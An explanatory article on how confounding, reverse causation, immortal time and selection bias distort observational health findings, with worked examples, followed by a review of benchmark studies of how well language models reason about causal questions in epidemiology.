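# Can language models tell confounded associations from causal findings in health research?

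## Why is an association in health data so often not a cause?

Epidemiology is the study of who falls ill and why. Its most common tool is the observational study, in which researchers record people's exposures (a food, a drug, a pollutant) and what happens to them afterwards, without assigning the exposures. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ only by luck at the start. But trials are expensive and often short, and many exposures can't be tested this way. For example, it would be unethical to assign teenagers to forty years of smoking. Much of the advice about diet, drugs and habits therefore rests on observational studies, which are much better at showing that an exposure and a disease go together than that one causes the other.

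People now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise, grade and combine health studies, to answer health questions from them, and to help produce new ones. All of these tasks require distinguishing associations from causes, and experienced researchers have confused the two.

An association is a statistical link between an exposure and an outcome, whatever its source. A causal effect is the difference in outcome that would follow from changing the exposure. For a drug, this could be the risk of death if everyone in a group took it minus the risk if nobody in that group did. No study can observe both risks, because each person either takes the drug or does not. Researchers compare different people instead, so the accuracy of their estimate depends on how alike those people are. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* (Bashir, Botelho and colleagues,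 2026) gives the example of yellow fingertips, which may help a dentist predict gum disease because smoking both stains the fingers and harms the gums, although cleaning the fingers would not change the gums.

### How the distortions arise

Smoking is a confounder in that example, meaning a common cause of the exposure and the outcome that produces or distorts the association between them. Another case concerns beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots. By the 1980s many studies had found less cancer among people whose diet or blood contained more of it, but beta-carotene supplements did not prevent cancer in later randomised trials. The most likely explanation, according to Temple (2025) in *A Fresh Look at Problem Areas in Research Methodology in Nutrition*, is that beta-carotene was a marker of eating the fruit and vegetables that contain it. People who eat well also tend to smoke less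 and exercise more. Analysts try to allow for such differences, but they can only allow for what somebody measured. Temple cites a survey in which a third of cohort studies (studies that follow a group of people over time) included no indicator of social and economic position.

The healthy-user effect is a common form of confounding in research on prevention. It arises because people who take a preventive measure, or keep to it, are healthier in other ways too. One way to detect it, recommended by *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, is to look at an outcome that the measure could not plausibly affect. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes a study of nearly seven million people that allowed such a check. After one or two doses of an mRNA vaccine, people died of causes other than COVID-19 at 0.38 to 0.48 times the rate of the comparison groups, even after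 statistical adjustment. Because a COVID-19 vaccine would not halve deaths from all other causes, the vaccinated people must have been healthier to begin with. This finding is not evidence against the vaccines, which randomised trials had separately shown to prevent COVID-19, but it does indicate roughly how large the healthy-user effect can be.

In reverse causation, the outcome or its early stages change the exposure. For example, some people who don't drink alcohol are former drinkers who gave up because they were ill. Epidemiologists call them "sick quitters", and counting them as abstainers makes abstention look dangerous. Many cohort studies found that moderate drinkers had less heart disease than abstainers, and for years most experts took this as a sign that a little alcohol protects the heart. Temple concludes that moderate drinking gives very little protection, if any. Following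 people forward in time does not remove this bias, because the illness that made some of them stop drinking can begin before the study does.

Immortal time bias is harder to spot, since it comes from how the analyst classifies time. It occurs when the analyst counts the time a patient had to survive before treatment as treated time. Suppose that 1,000 patients are diagnosed on the same day and 100 of them die in the first six months. Doctors then give a useless drug to half of the 900 survivors, and 50 people in each half die over the next six months. An analyst counts deaths over the whole year and groups patients by whether they ever took the drug. The 450 treated patients have 50 deaths, or 11%. The other 550 have 150 deaths, or 27%, because everyone who died too early to get the drug is counted as untreated. The useless drug therefore appears to cut mortality by more than half. The difference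 disappears if follow-up starts at six months for everyone.

### Causal diagrams and a worked example

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which variables are assumed to cause which others. In a diagram of vitamin use and death, one arrow runs from health-consciousness to vitamin use, because health-conscious people buy vitamins, and another runs to death, because they live longer. If the vitamin does nothing, there is no arrow from vitamin use to death, but the two will still be associated because a path connects them through their common cause.

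An invented example shows how strong such an association can be. Of 1,000 vitamin users, 800 are health-conscious, compared with 200 of 1,000 non-users. Health-conscious people have a 5% risk of dying during the study and the others have a 15% risk, whether or not they take the vitamin.

| | Health-conscious | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin users | 40 deaths among 800 (5%) | 30 deaths among 200 (15%) | 70 among 1,000 (7%) |
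| Non-users | 10 deaths among 200 (5%) | 120 deaths among 800 (15%) | 130 among 1,000 (13%) |

In the example, 7% of vitamin users die, compared with 13% of non-users, a ratio of 0.54. A headline could truthfully report that vitamin users were 46% less likely to die, even though the vitamin has no effect. A bigger study would not help, since a million people in the same proportions would give the same ratio, only more precisely.

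Adjustment helps because it compares like with like. Within each column of the table, users and non-users die at the same rate, so the ratio is 1. To get a single figure for everybody, the analyst weights the risk in each column by that column's share of the whole population. Half of the 2,000 people are health-conscious, so the adjusted risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10% for users, and the same calculation gives 10% for non-users. A randomised trial instead assigns the vitamin by chance, such as by tossing a coin. Health-consciousness then no longer influences vitamin use, so that arrow disappears from the diagram, and each arm has about the same share of health-conscious people.

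Adjustment works perfectly here only because the example assumes a perfect measure of health-consciousness. Suppose a questionnaire classifies 80% of people correctly. Adjusting for its answers then moves the ratio only from 0.54 to 0.64. The analyst will report having adjusted for health-consciousness, but most of the false benefit remains. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding.

Causal diagrams show why adjusting for every available variable is a mistake: it can create associations that adjustment was meant to remove. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 have a broken leg, 100 have pneumonia and 10 have both, the number expected by chance if neither condition affects the other. The hospital admits everyone with either condition, 190 people in all. Among the 100 inpatients with a broken leg, 10% have pneumonia. All 90 inpatients without a broken leg have pneumonia, since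 that is the only other reason for admission. Within the hospital, a broken leg therefore appears to protect strongly against pneumonia, even though the two conditions are unrelated in the town as a whole.

In the diagram, arrows run from the broken leg and from pneumonia into admission, which is their common effect. A common effect, or "collider", creates no association between its causes unless the analyst adjusts for it or studies only people who have it. Doing either can make unrelated causes appear associated, because among people who have the effect, those without one cause are more likely to have the other. A common cause, in contrast, creates a false association when the analyst ignores it, and adjusting for it removes that association. Analysts often cannot tell a common cause from a common effect using the data alone, since each may correlate with both of the other variables. They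 have to decide which way the arrows point from knowledge of the subject, and Bashir and colleagues warn that a diagram is only as credible as the hypotheses behind it.

The hospital example is a case of selection bias, which is distortion caused by who enters or stays in the analysis. It is a frequent risk in medical research because researchers often recruit their subjects in clinics. Bashir and colleagues describe a version called index event bias, which can arise when a study includes only people who already have a disease. For instance, heart attack patients who never smoked are more likely to have had some other cause, perhaps a worse one, so smoking can appear harmless to patients' later health.

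### Hormone therapy and the heart

The best-known conflict between observational research and a trial concerns hormone therapy after menopause. In December 2000, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues reported on 70,533 women in the Nurses' Health Study, some of whom had been followed for 20 years, in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*. After adjustment for age, the risk of a major coronary event (a heart attack or a death from coronary disease) was 0.54 times as high in current hormone users as in women who had never used hormones. Adjusting also for weight, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and several other factors raised this ratio to 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.52 to 0.71. Adjusting further for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. The ratio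 was also 0.64 for women taking estrogen combined with progestin.

Findings of this kind changed medical practice. According to the Women's Health Initiative's *WHI response to FDA Expert Panel on MHT use* (2025), 38.5% of American women aged 52 to 65 were using hormones by 2001–2002, and the enthusiasm for using them to prevent heart attacks came from non-randomised studies.

The Women's Health Initiative tested the idea by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or to placebo. Its monitoring board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the harms outweighed the benefits. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) gives a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 1.29, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.63. (A hazard ratio is the rate of an event among treated people who have not yet had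 it, divided by the same rate among untreated people.) That meant seven extra coronary events a year for every 10,000 women treated. A later count from the same trial lowered the ratio to 1.18, with an interval that includes no effect, so the evidence of harm to the heart is weaker than it first appeared, but the trial still did not support a 40% reduction. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports a parallel trial of estrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy, with 201 coronary events on the hormone and 217 on placebo.

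The healthy-user effect, which textbooks often blame, is probably part of the explanation: hormone users were leaner, smoked less and no doubt differed in ways that no questionnaire caught. *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, including Grodstein and Manson, 2008) complicates that explanation by reanalyzing the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, an approach now known as target trial emulation. It compared women who started combined hormones with women who did not, with follow-up counted from the moment of starting. The hazard ratio was 0.96 (interval 0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up and 1.42 over the first two years, though both intervals included no effect.

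The newer analysis covered the same nurses, with the same unmeasured habits, yet most of the apparent protection disappeared, so those habits cannot account for all of it. The older analysis compared current users with never-users, and current users are mostly women who have already come through their first years on the drug. If the risk is highest early on, this comparison misses much of it. The nurses also reported their hormone use only every two years, so the first months of treatment were poorly covered, as Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement with the trial to differences in length of follow-up and in time since menopause, which was longer on average for the women in the trial.

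Researchers still dispute whether the timing of hormone therapy matters. *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women*, a review from January 2026, cites trial hazard ratios of 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) for combined therapy and 0.59 (0.38 to 0.90) for estrogen alone among women who started early. These ratios come from subgroups that researchers examined after the fact, so they are suggestive at best.

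The old figures have come back. HHS's *FDA Initiates Removal of Black Box Warnings*, a fact sheet that the US health department issued in November 2025, lists the treatment's benefits and directly afterwards says it is "associated with" a 50% reduction in heart attack risk. That wording is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the treatment lowers the risk. The broadcaster KTVZ pointed out that a paper the head of the Food and Drug Administration cited for a similar number also states that randomised trials show no effect on coronary disease in women across all ages.

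### The placebo that seemed to save lives

The true effect of hormones is still partly in doubt, so it is hard to say how large the error was. The Coronary Drug Project is a clearer case. Beginning in 1966, the trial gave men who had survived a heart attack one of five drugs or a placebo. One of the drugs, clofibrate, did not reduce deaths overall. Yet among men assigned to it, those who took at least 80% of their pills had a five-year mortality of 15.0%, against 24.6% for the rest. The investigators found a similar gap in the placebo arm, 15.1% against 28.2%, as Curt Furberg recounts in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*. The gap in the clofibrate arm is therefore not good evidence that the drug worked for the men who took it.

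An inert pill could not plausibly prevent nearly half of the men's deaths, so the gap of 13.1 percentage points had to come from differences between the men. In 1980 the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, and the gap shrank only to 9.4 points. The pattern is common. In a later aspirin trial, mortality was 5.1% among men and women who took their placebo faithfully and 22.0% among those who did not. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes an analysis in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo had 1.56 times the death rate and twice the hip fracture rate of the other women.

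For decades teachers used the 1980 result to show that no adjustment can make such groups comparable. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, thought this too pessimistic. They reanalysed the data and identified two weaknesses in the original method. It counted a man who missed a clinic visit as having taken no pills, but men often missed visits because they were close to death, so dying men were more likely to be classed as non-adherers. It also adjusted only for information from the start of the trial, so it could not account for a man who developed heart failure in his third year and might therefore stop taking his pills and then die.

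When a man missed a visit, Murray and Hernán used his last known pill-taking. They also used the health records from every visit to reweight the men, so that at each point those who took their pills and those who did not had similar medical histories. With the new definition of adherence, the unadjusted gap was 11.0 points. Adjusting for characteristics at the start reduced it to 7.0, and adjusting for what happened afterwards reduced it to 2.5, with an interval of −2.1 to 7.0. The drop from the original 13.1 to 2.5 is therefore partly due to the change of definition. A further reanalysis, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018), put the gap at 0.01 points, and its alternative models gave results between −0.7 and 4.5. The 0.01 estimate is less informative than the 2016 result because its interval is much wider, running from −12.2 to 13.2, and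 just includes the original gap.

Careful adjustment can therefore remove a bias that cruder adjustment left mostly in place, if researchers have recorded the right variables often enough. But Murray and Hernán knew in advance that the true effect was about zero. A researcher studying a real drug doesn't know the true effect, and might well publish a remaining gap of 9.4 points as a benefit.

### Smoking, and the opposite mistake

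Rejecting all observational studies would be a serious error, as the history of smoking shows. In 1950 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill then asked British doctors about their smoking and tracked their causes of death. By 1956 the lung cancer death rate among the heaviest smokers was more than twenty times that among non-smokers, with moderate smokers in between.

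Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had done most to establish randomised experiments, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. He suggested that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Such a confounder could in principle explain the association, but in 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated how unevenly it would have to be distributed. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and smoking itself has no effect, the hidden factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody could name a factor that came close. In the vitamin example, carelessness was four times as common among non-users and tripled the risk of death, yet non-users had less than twice the risk of death of users.

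The size of the association was only part of the case that smoking causes cancer. Risk rose with the number of cigarettes and fell after people quit, studies in different countries agreed, and tobacco tar produced tumours in animals. Each of these findings might have had a non-causal explanation, but no single confounder explained them all. Although no trial ever assigned people to smoke, the causal conclusion is as secure as any in medicine.

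Smoking is an extreme case. Most associations in nutrition or drug research are far smaller, so a confounder could much more easily explain them. Even in these fields, observational studies are more reliable than their reputation suggests. Temple cites 97 comparisons between trials and cohort studies of diet and disease, in which the two methods gave similar results overall when they examined an identical exposure. Beta-carotene from a pill, for example, is not the same exposure as beta-carotene from a carrot. Trials also have weaknesses. Many are short, and many recruit people who are already ill, when a change of diet may come too late to matter.

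### What to mark a model against

Because the truth about a health association can be this hard to establish, any test of a language model depends on its answer key, the standard that decides which answers are correct. Some tests use formal logic. Given a causal diagram, the variables to adjust for follow mathematically, so the key is beyond dispute, but a high score does not show that the model could draw the right diagram for a real disease. Other tests use an expert list, such as the confounders that specialists would name for coffee and heart disease. These test real medical knowledge, but experts disagree and leave things out, so a correct answer can be marked wrong. A third kind of key is the conclusion of a published review. It shows whether a model weighs a body of studies as careful reviewers did, but it includes any mistakes those reviewers made. A trial result comes closest to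 a fact about the world, but only for the people, dose and timing in that trial; a key taken from the Women's Health Initiative might be wrong for a woman of 51. When the key comes from a published list, review or trial, the model may also be recalling the answer from its training. Whatever the key, a test needs no-effect controls, which are items where the right answer is that no causal relation exists or that nobody can conclude one. Without them, a model that calls every association a cause could get full marks.

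## Do models pass tests of causal reasoning in epidemiology?

Handling causal questions in epidemiology takes two separate skills. The first is deriving an answer from a causal structure given in the question. In the vitamin example, anyone who has the diagram and the death rates can calculate that the vitamin has no effect. The second is recognising when the evidence can't support a causal answer, as would be the case if nobody had recorded health-consciousness. A model with only the first skill could do the arithmetic correctly without recognising that the data can't answer the question.

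### Answering from a given causal diagram

The best-known test of the first skill is CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It generates yes/no questions of ten types. Each question describes a small causal diagram in words and gives some probabilities, and the program computes the right answer by formal rules. An invented item in the same form might read:

> Severity of illness affects who takes a drug and who dies. The drug also affects who dies. No other factors are involved. Among severely ill patients, 50% die without the drug and 40% die with it. Among the others, 10% die without it and 5% die with it. Half of all patients are severely ill. Does the drug lower the chance of death?

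Weighting the two groups equally gives a risk of 30% without the drug and 22.5% with it, so the answer is yes. If doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients, a raw comparison could show a higher risk with the drug.

Guessing on the CLadder benchmark gives a score of about 50%. The original scores were 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). Newer models do far better. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 9,866 freshly generated CLadder items. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.4% when they answered at once, and 94.7% and 93.5% when they could reason first.

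Clarke and colleagues nevertheless doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning, because CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. Many can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities, as in the invented item, where 50% and 40% give the right answer without any weighting. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% after training on surface features such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contained words like "increase". Deleting the description of the causal diagram, which a formal solution needs, lowered the scores of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still beat chance by 11 to 21 points. A sound reasoner could beat chance slightly on such items, since some answers follow from the diagram alone, but probably not by that much.

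They suggest that the models saw CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns, which is plausible because copies have been public since 2023. Four open models that had probably never seen the questions scored between 52% and 64%, and all four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples.

However, one of their results fits this explanation badly. They also tried CounterBench, a test with similar questions and abstract variable names. The small models they had trained on CLadder scored 59% to 72% there, and the random forest scored 79%, so CLadder's patterns evidently help on CounterBench. The commercial models scored between 48% and 53%. If they had learned the same patterns, they should have had some of the same advantage. Sound reasoning explains their scores just as poorly. Requiring a one-word answer may have lowered the scores, although GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better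 when they could reason first. It remains unclear what produces the high CLadder scores.

One group of 432 CLadder items describes two causes of a common effect, such as a broken leg and pneumonia that both lead to hospital. Each item reports a correlation and asks whether one cause affects the other. The correct conclusion is always that there is no effect. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 94.5% of the items right, GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7% and GPT-5.2 58.6%. Some of the errors may not mean that the model inferred an effect that doesn't exist. Some items ask whether one variable does *not* affect the other, and a model that answered "no" to both phrasings would get about half the items right if the phrasings were equally common. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, scored 50.0%.

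CLadder is also a closed test, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out: each item supplies the diagram and the numbers.

### Working out which diagrams fit the data

Corr2Cause, another test by Jin and colleagues, does not provide the diagram. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, followed by a causal claim. The right answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every diagram that fits the list. Suppose that A correlates with B, and B with C, but A and C are unrelated among people with the same value of B. A may cause B, which then causes C; C may cause B, which then causes A; or B may cause both A and C. The right answer for the claim "A causes B" is therefore "no", even though the claim could be true.

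Sometimes the correlations do force a conclusion. One real item describes five variables and claims that A and C have a common effect. The right answer is yes, for these reasons:

- A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, so both must be causes of C.
- B and D are unrelated once A and C are held fixed. B's influence must therefore pass through C, which means that an arrow runs from C to D.
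- A and D stay linked whatever is held fixed, so an arrow joins them. It must run from A to D, because the reverse would create a loop from A to C to D and back to A.
- D is therefore an effect of both A and C.

Only 180 of the 1,162 test items have the answer "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. Researchers therefore report an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of "yes" items that it gets right. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a model that always answers "no" scores 0.

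GPT-4 originally scored 29.1, against 20.4 for random guessing, and only 21% of its "yes" answers were correct. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, July 2025) reported much higher scores for models that reason before answering. Given a single prompt explaining the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for recovering causal diagrams from correlations, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. Splitting the procedure into four prompts raised the scores to 83.8 and 79.8.

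*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, September 2026) shows most clearly where models go wrong. In the study, models first summarized which causal relationships the correlations allow, then checked the claim against that summary. The summary lists which variables are directly linked. A link gets an arrow if it points the same way in every causal diagram that fits the correlations, and a plain line otherwise.

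This raised the F1 score of Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, from 77.5 to 86.5 on average over three runs, with gains ranging from 4.0 to 12.8 points. The comparison was demanding because the baseline prompt already explained the PC algorithm. Models with strong baselines gained less. In single runs, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 85.4 to 88.6 and Gemma-4-31B from 85.4 to 87.4. On the item about A and C, the baseline Qwen model dropped the link between A and D during 47,000 characters of reasoning and answered "no", but it answered "yes" with the written summary.

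When Qwen wrote its analysis as free text before answering, its score fell from 73.0 to 67.6, mostly because it answered "yes" too often. So the benefit seems to come from having a fixed place to record each link.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the diagram. They hid the list of correlations and gave Qwen only a diagram and a claim, then swapped in a different valid diagram that reversed the right answer. Qwen changed its answer to match in 173 of 192 cases. When it could also see the original correlations, which contradicted the new diagram, it switched in only 28% of cases. Memorised question patterns could hardly produce the first result, so it is better evidence than any CLadder score that a current model can reason from a diagram, at least when the diagram is the only evidence it has.

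Most of the remaining errors came from building the diagram. Between 19% and 23% of items yielded no valid summary. On a sample of 128 items, supplying correct diagrams removed most of the mistakes, mainly where the model had produced no usable diagram.

In one full run, baseline Qwen asserted a causal claim that the data did not support on 27 of the 982 items with the answer "no", or 2.7%. With the written summary, it did so on 20 of the 982. If anything, this fairly small model was too cautious, since it more often missed conclusions that did follow, on 61 of the 180 "yes" items at baseline and 28 with the summary.

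A "no" answer in Corr2Cause can mean either that a claim is false or that its truth can't be determined from the information given. The items also assume that there are no hidden variables and that every stated correlation is exact, which no real cohort study can guarantee.

### Recognising that no causal answer exists

*CausalNHANES*, a test posted in August 2026, is closer to epidemiology, and models appear to do much worse on it. Gao, Lin and Hu (2026) built its questions around NHANES, a large American survey that interviews and examines a sample of the population. They gave nine models 80 scenarios each. Sixty were ordinary tasks, such as drawing a causal diagram, making inferences from descriptive statistics, or reasoning about what would have happened under a different exposure. Naming confounders counted only as a pass/fail check. The other 20 were no-effect controls.

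Software marked all the answers by searching the medical literature for a consensus and checking the answers against formal rules of causal logic. A model that asserted a causal relationship in even one control could not enter the main ranking. All nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K2.6, ERNIE 4.5 and Doubao, failed at least one control, so the ranking is empty. The abstract concludes that current models "lack genuine causal reasoning capability" and calls the weakness architectural.

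That conclusion does not follow from the result, because getting all 20 items right is a very strict standard. A model that has a 90% chance of getting each control right has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting all 20 right. The chance that nine such models each fail at least one control is therefore (1 − 0.9²⁰)⁹, or about 31%. This calculation assumes that all nine models are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. The table repeats it for other levels of accuracy.

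| Accuracy per control | Chance that one model passes all 20 | Chance that all nine fail at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 90% |
| 90% | 12% | 31% |
| 95% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | less than one in a million |

The headline result is evidence that the models are not near-perfect, but it would be unsurprising even if they were right nine times out of ten. Independence is also a strong assumption, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. A single control with a faulty answer key could also disqualify all nine models, and such an error is a real possibility because automated searches supplied part of the key.

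The abstract does not report the pass rate per item, which would settle the question. Nine failures among the 180 control answers could have produced the same empty ranking as 180 failures, so the result is compatible with any overall pass rate from 0% to 95%. The abstract also reports no comparison with epidemiologists, who might not get 20 out of 20 either. But Kimi K2.6 broke the test's logical rules at a rate of 49.0%, which suggests a serious weakness in at least that model.

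Another test, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), does publish rates. It gave twelve models invented stories from health and many other fields, with matching data files, and let them write and run code. Some questions have no answer because a hidden confounder in the story makes the effect impossible to calculate from the data, and the model earns the point only by declining to answer. The researchers set a "realistic" exam, with a mix of problems modelled on real datasets, and a harder one, and ran each three times. They first posted the test in July 2026 and later added newer models.

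The table gives results for seven of the twelve. Each percentage is a share of the questions that had no answer or that the model declined to answer.

| Model | Realistic exam: answered when it should have declined | Realistic exam: declined when it should have answered | Hard exam: answered when it should have declined | Hard exam: declined when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
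| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 6% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 2% | 48% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48% | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 2% | 48% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 65% | 6% | 45% | 20% |

The two kinds of error need to be reported together, because a model that declined every question would never invent an effect but would be useless. GPT-6 Astra made almost no errors of either kind. Several other models answered about half of the unanswerable questions on the realistic exam, even though they read the stories correctly. Across all twelve models, 606 of 612 attempts to reconstruct a story's causal diagram were perfect. The realistic exam has only about 16 unanswerable questions, so its percentages are rough. Claude Fable 5.1's figure on that exam may also include refusals by its provider's safety filter, which count as failures.

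Many of the errors involve stories with an unmeasured confounder and an instrument, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing the exposure. In one example, the instrument is a subsidy that encourages farmers to irrigate, and nobody measures soil permeability, which affects both irrigation and erosion. On the hard exam, the share of such questions that models handled correctly ranged from 30% to 100%. When the story had a hidden confounder and two indirect markers of it, ten of the twelve models correctly declined more than 92% of the time.

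Leban and colleagues' answer key is stricter than ordinary practice. It counts an effect as answerable only if it follows from the diagram and the data alone. Epidemiologists and economists do estimate effects from instruments, but only by adding assumptions, for example that the treatment works equally well for everyone. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be what a working analyst would have offered, though a careful analyst would state the assumption. GPT-6 Astra's results are still evidence against the claim that the way language models are built prevents them from recognising unanswerable causal questions. Models differ widely in this skill, and a model's ability to read a diagram predicts it poorly.

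### Multiple-choice questions about real papers

Both skills matter in practice when someone reads a published study. EpiQAL, first posted in January 2026, tests models on questions about real epidemiological articles. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EpiQAL*, used a language model to write about 1,430 multiple-choice questions from 500 articles in a journal on neglected tropical diseases. Three other models checked the answers, and a person reviewed doubtful cases. The questions fall into three sets:

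- Fact recall. One question asks which measure the World Health Organization recommends for judging deworming drugs (the egg reduction rate).
- Inference from several findings. One asks what best distinguishes dogs that survive rabies from those that die (antibodies in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord).
- Reconstructing a conclusion after the researchers have removed the article's Discussion section. One asks what an experiment in macaques implies about a drug for Marburg virus (it markedly improves survival).

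The researchers tested fifteen models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do. When prompted to reason step by step, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking answered 93% of the recall questions, 87% of the inference questions and 72% of the conclusion questions exactly right. GPT-5-mini scored 92%, 63% and 56%.

Mistral-7B, a small, older model, scored highest on the conclusion questions, at 81%. This probably reflects the question format more than understanding. The models are told that any number of options may be correct, but every inference and conclusion question has exactly one correct answer. Exact-match scoring gives no credit to a model that picks a second option along with the correct one, and Mistral-7B nearly always picked only one. The much larger Mistral-Large scored higher than Mistral-7B on a measure that gives partial credit.

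The models' scores depend partly on reading the articles. When Wei and colleagues replaced the correct article with a random one, exact matches on the recall and conclusion questions fell almost to zero. On the inference questions, GPT-4.1-nano scored 24 percentage points higher with the right article than with only the question and options, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini gained very little. Those two models may have relied on what they already knew or on hints in the wording.

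On the conclusion questions, models chose wrong options that presented a speculation or a limitation as a finding 21% of the time, and wrong options that reversed cause and effect 13% of the time. Both errors would matter in a summary of a real study.

A high score would still be weak evidence that a model can judge whether an association is causal. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not separate epidemiological reasoning from general scientific reading, and they did not measure how epidemiologists would score. Many of the questions do not involve confounding, and some, like the one about macaques, concern experiments. For the conclusion questions, the answer key comes from the article's Discussion section. The checks require the rest of the article to support that conclusion, but the checkers were mostly language models, which might accept an overstatement made in the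 Discussion.

Choosing the best of five conclusions in a multiple-choice test is also easier than noticing, unprompted, that a cohort study compared current users of a drug with people who never took it. Each inference and conclusion question has one right option, so a model never earns a point by answering that the study supports none of the conclusions offered, which is often the correct judgement of an observational study.

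## Can models say what confounds a particular association?

Readers of a cohort study have to think of the explanations it left out, because no formal rule supplies them. The rules of causal diagrams help only after someone has drawn the arrows, and *Causal diagrams in systems epidemiology* illustrates that the same data can fit several diagrams. A variable may be a common cause of the exposure and outcome in one diagram but a step between them in another, where adjusting for it would hide a real effect.

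In studies of statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs, whether cholesterol is a confounder depends on when it is measured. Cholesterol before treatment is a confounder because high levels lead doctors to prescribe a statin and also cause heart disease. Cholesterol after treatment is the main route by which the drug works, so adjusting for it removes much of the drug's benefit from the estimate. The role of doctor visits is also ambiguous. Frequent visitors get more preventive drugs and more diagnoses, which can make visits a common cause of both. But illness also sends people to the doctor, so a study limited to frequent visitors can repeat the error in the hospital example with the broken legs. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes this problem in studies of medical records.

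A model asked for confounders can always list age, sex, income, smoking, diet and exercise. The list looks expert because much of it is usually right, but it omits confounders specific to the case, such as the illness that made a former drinker give up alcohol. It can also include variables that couldn't be confounders in the study at hand. For example, sex can't confound any association in the Coronary Drug Project, because all the participants were men.

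### The Coronary Drug Project as a test

The fullest early test of models used that same trial, in which men who took their placebo faithfully were much more likely to survive. In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) asked three models about 172 variables that might confound the link between taking the pills and surviving. Murray had co-written the reanalyses that nearly eliminated the difference in survival.

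The answer key combined the investigators' list from 1980, the list from the 2016 reanalysis, and a diagram that a group of experts published in 2024. The experts had added variables such as depression and education, and removed others, such as blood pressure during the trial, for lack of evidence of a link. Huntington-Klein and Murray also included 60 variables that none of the three studies had selected, among them blood type and short-sightedness.

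The question took two forms. The direct form was whether a variable was a confounder. The indirect form was a pair of separate questions about the variable's relation to pill-taking and to death, and the variable counted as a confounder if the model reported a relation with both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered each question ten times between October and December 2024, and o1-preview answered each once.

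| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables labelled confounders, direct question | 60% | 72% | 59% |
| Variables labelled confounders, indirect question | 90% | 82% | 94% |
| Same label in all ten repeats, direct question | 65% | 63% | asked once |
| Same label in all ten repeats, indirect question | 76% | 40% | asked once |

On the direct question, the models labelled about 70% of the variables in the experts' final diagram as confounders, but only 53% to 63% of those the experts had newly added. They labelled trimmed variables as confounders more often than variables that were added and kept. On the indirect question, Claude and o1-preview accepted trimmed variables and non-confounders almost as often as real confounders. GPT-4o accepted trimmed variables most often of all, and in most of its repeats it labelled more than half of the non-confounders as confounders.

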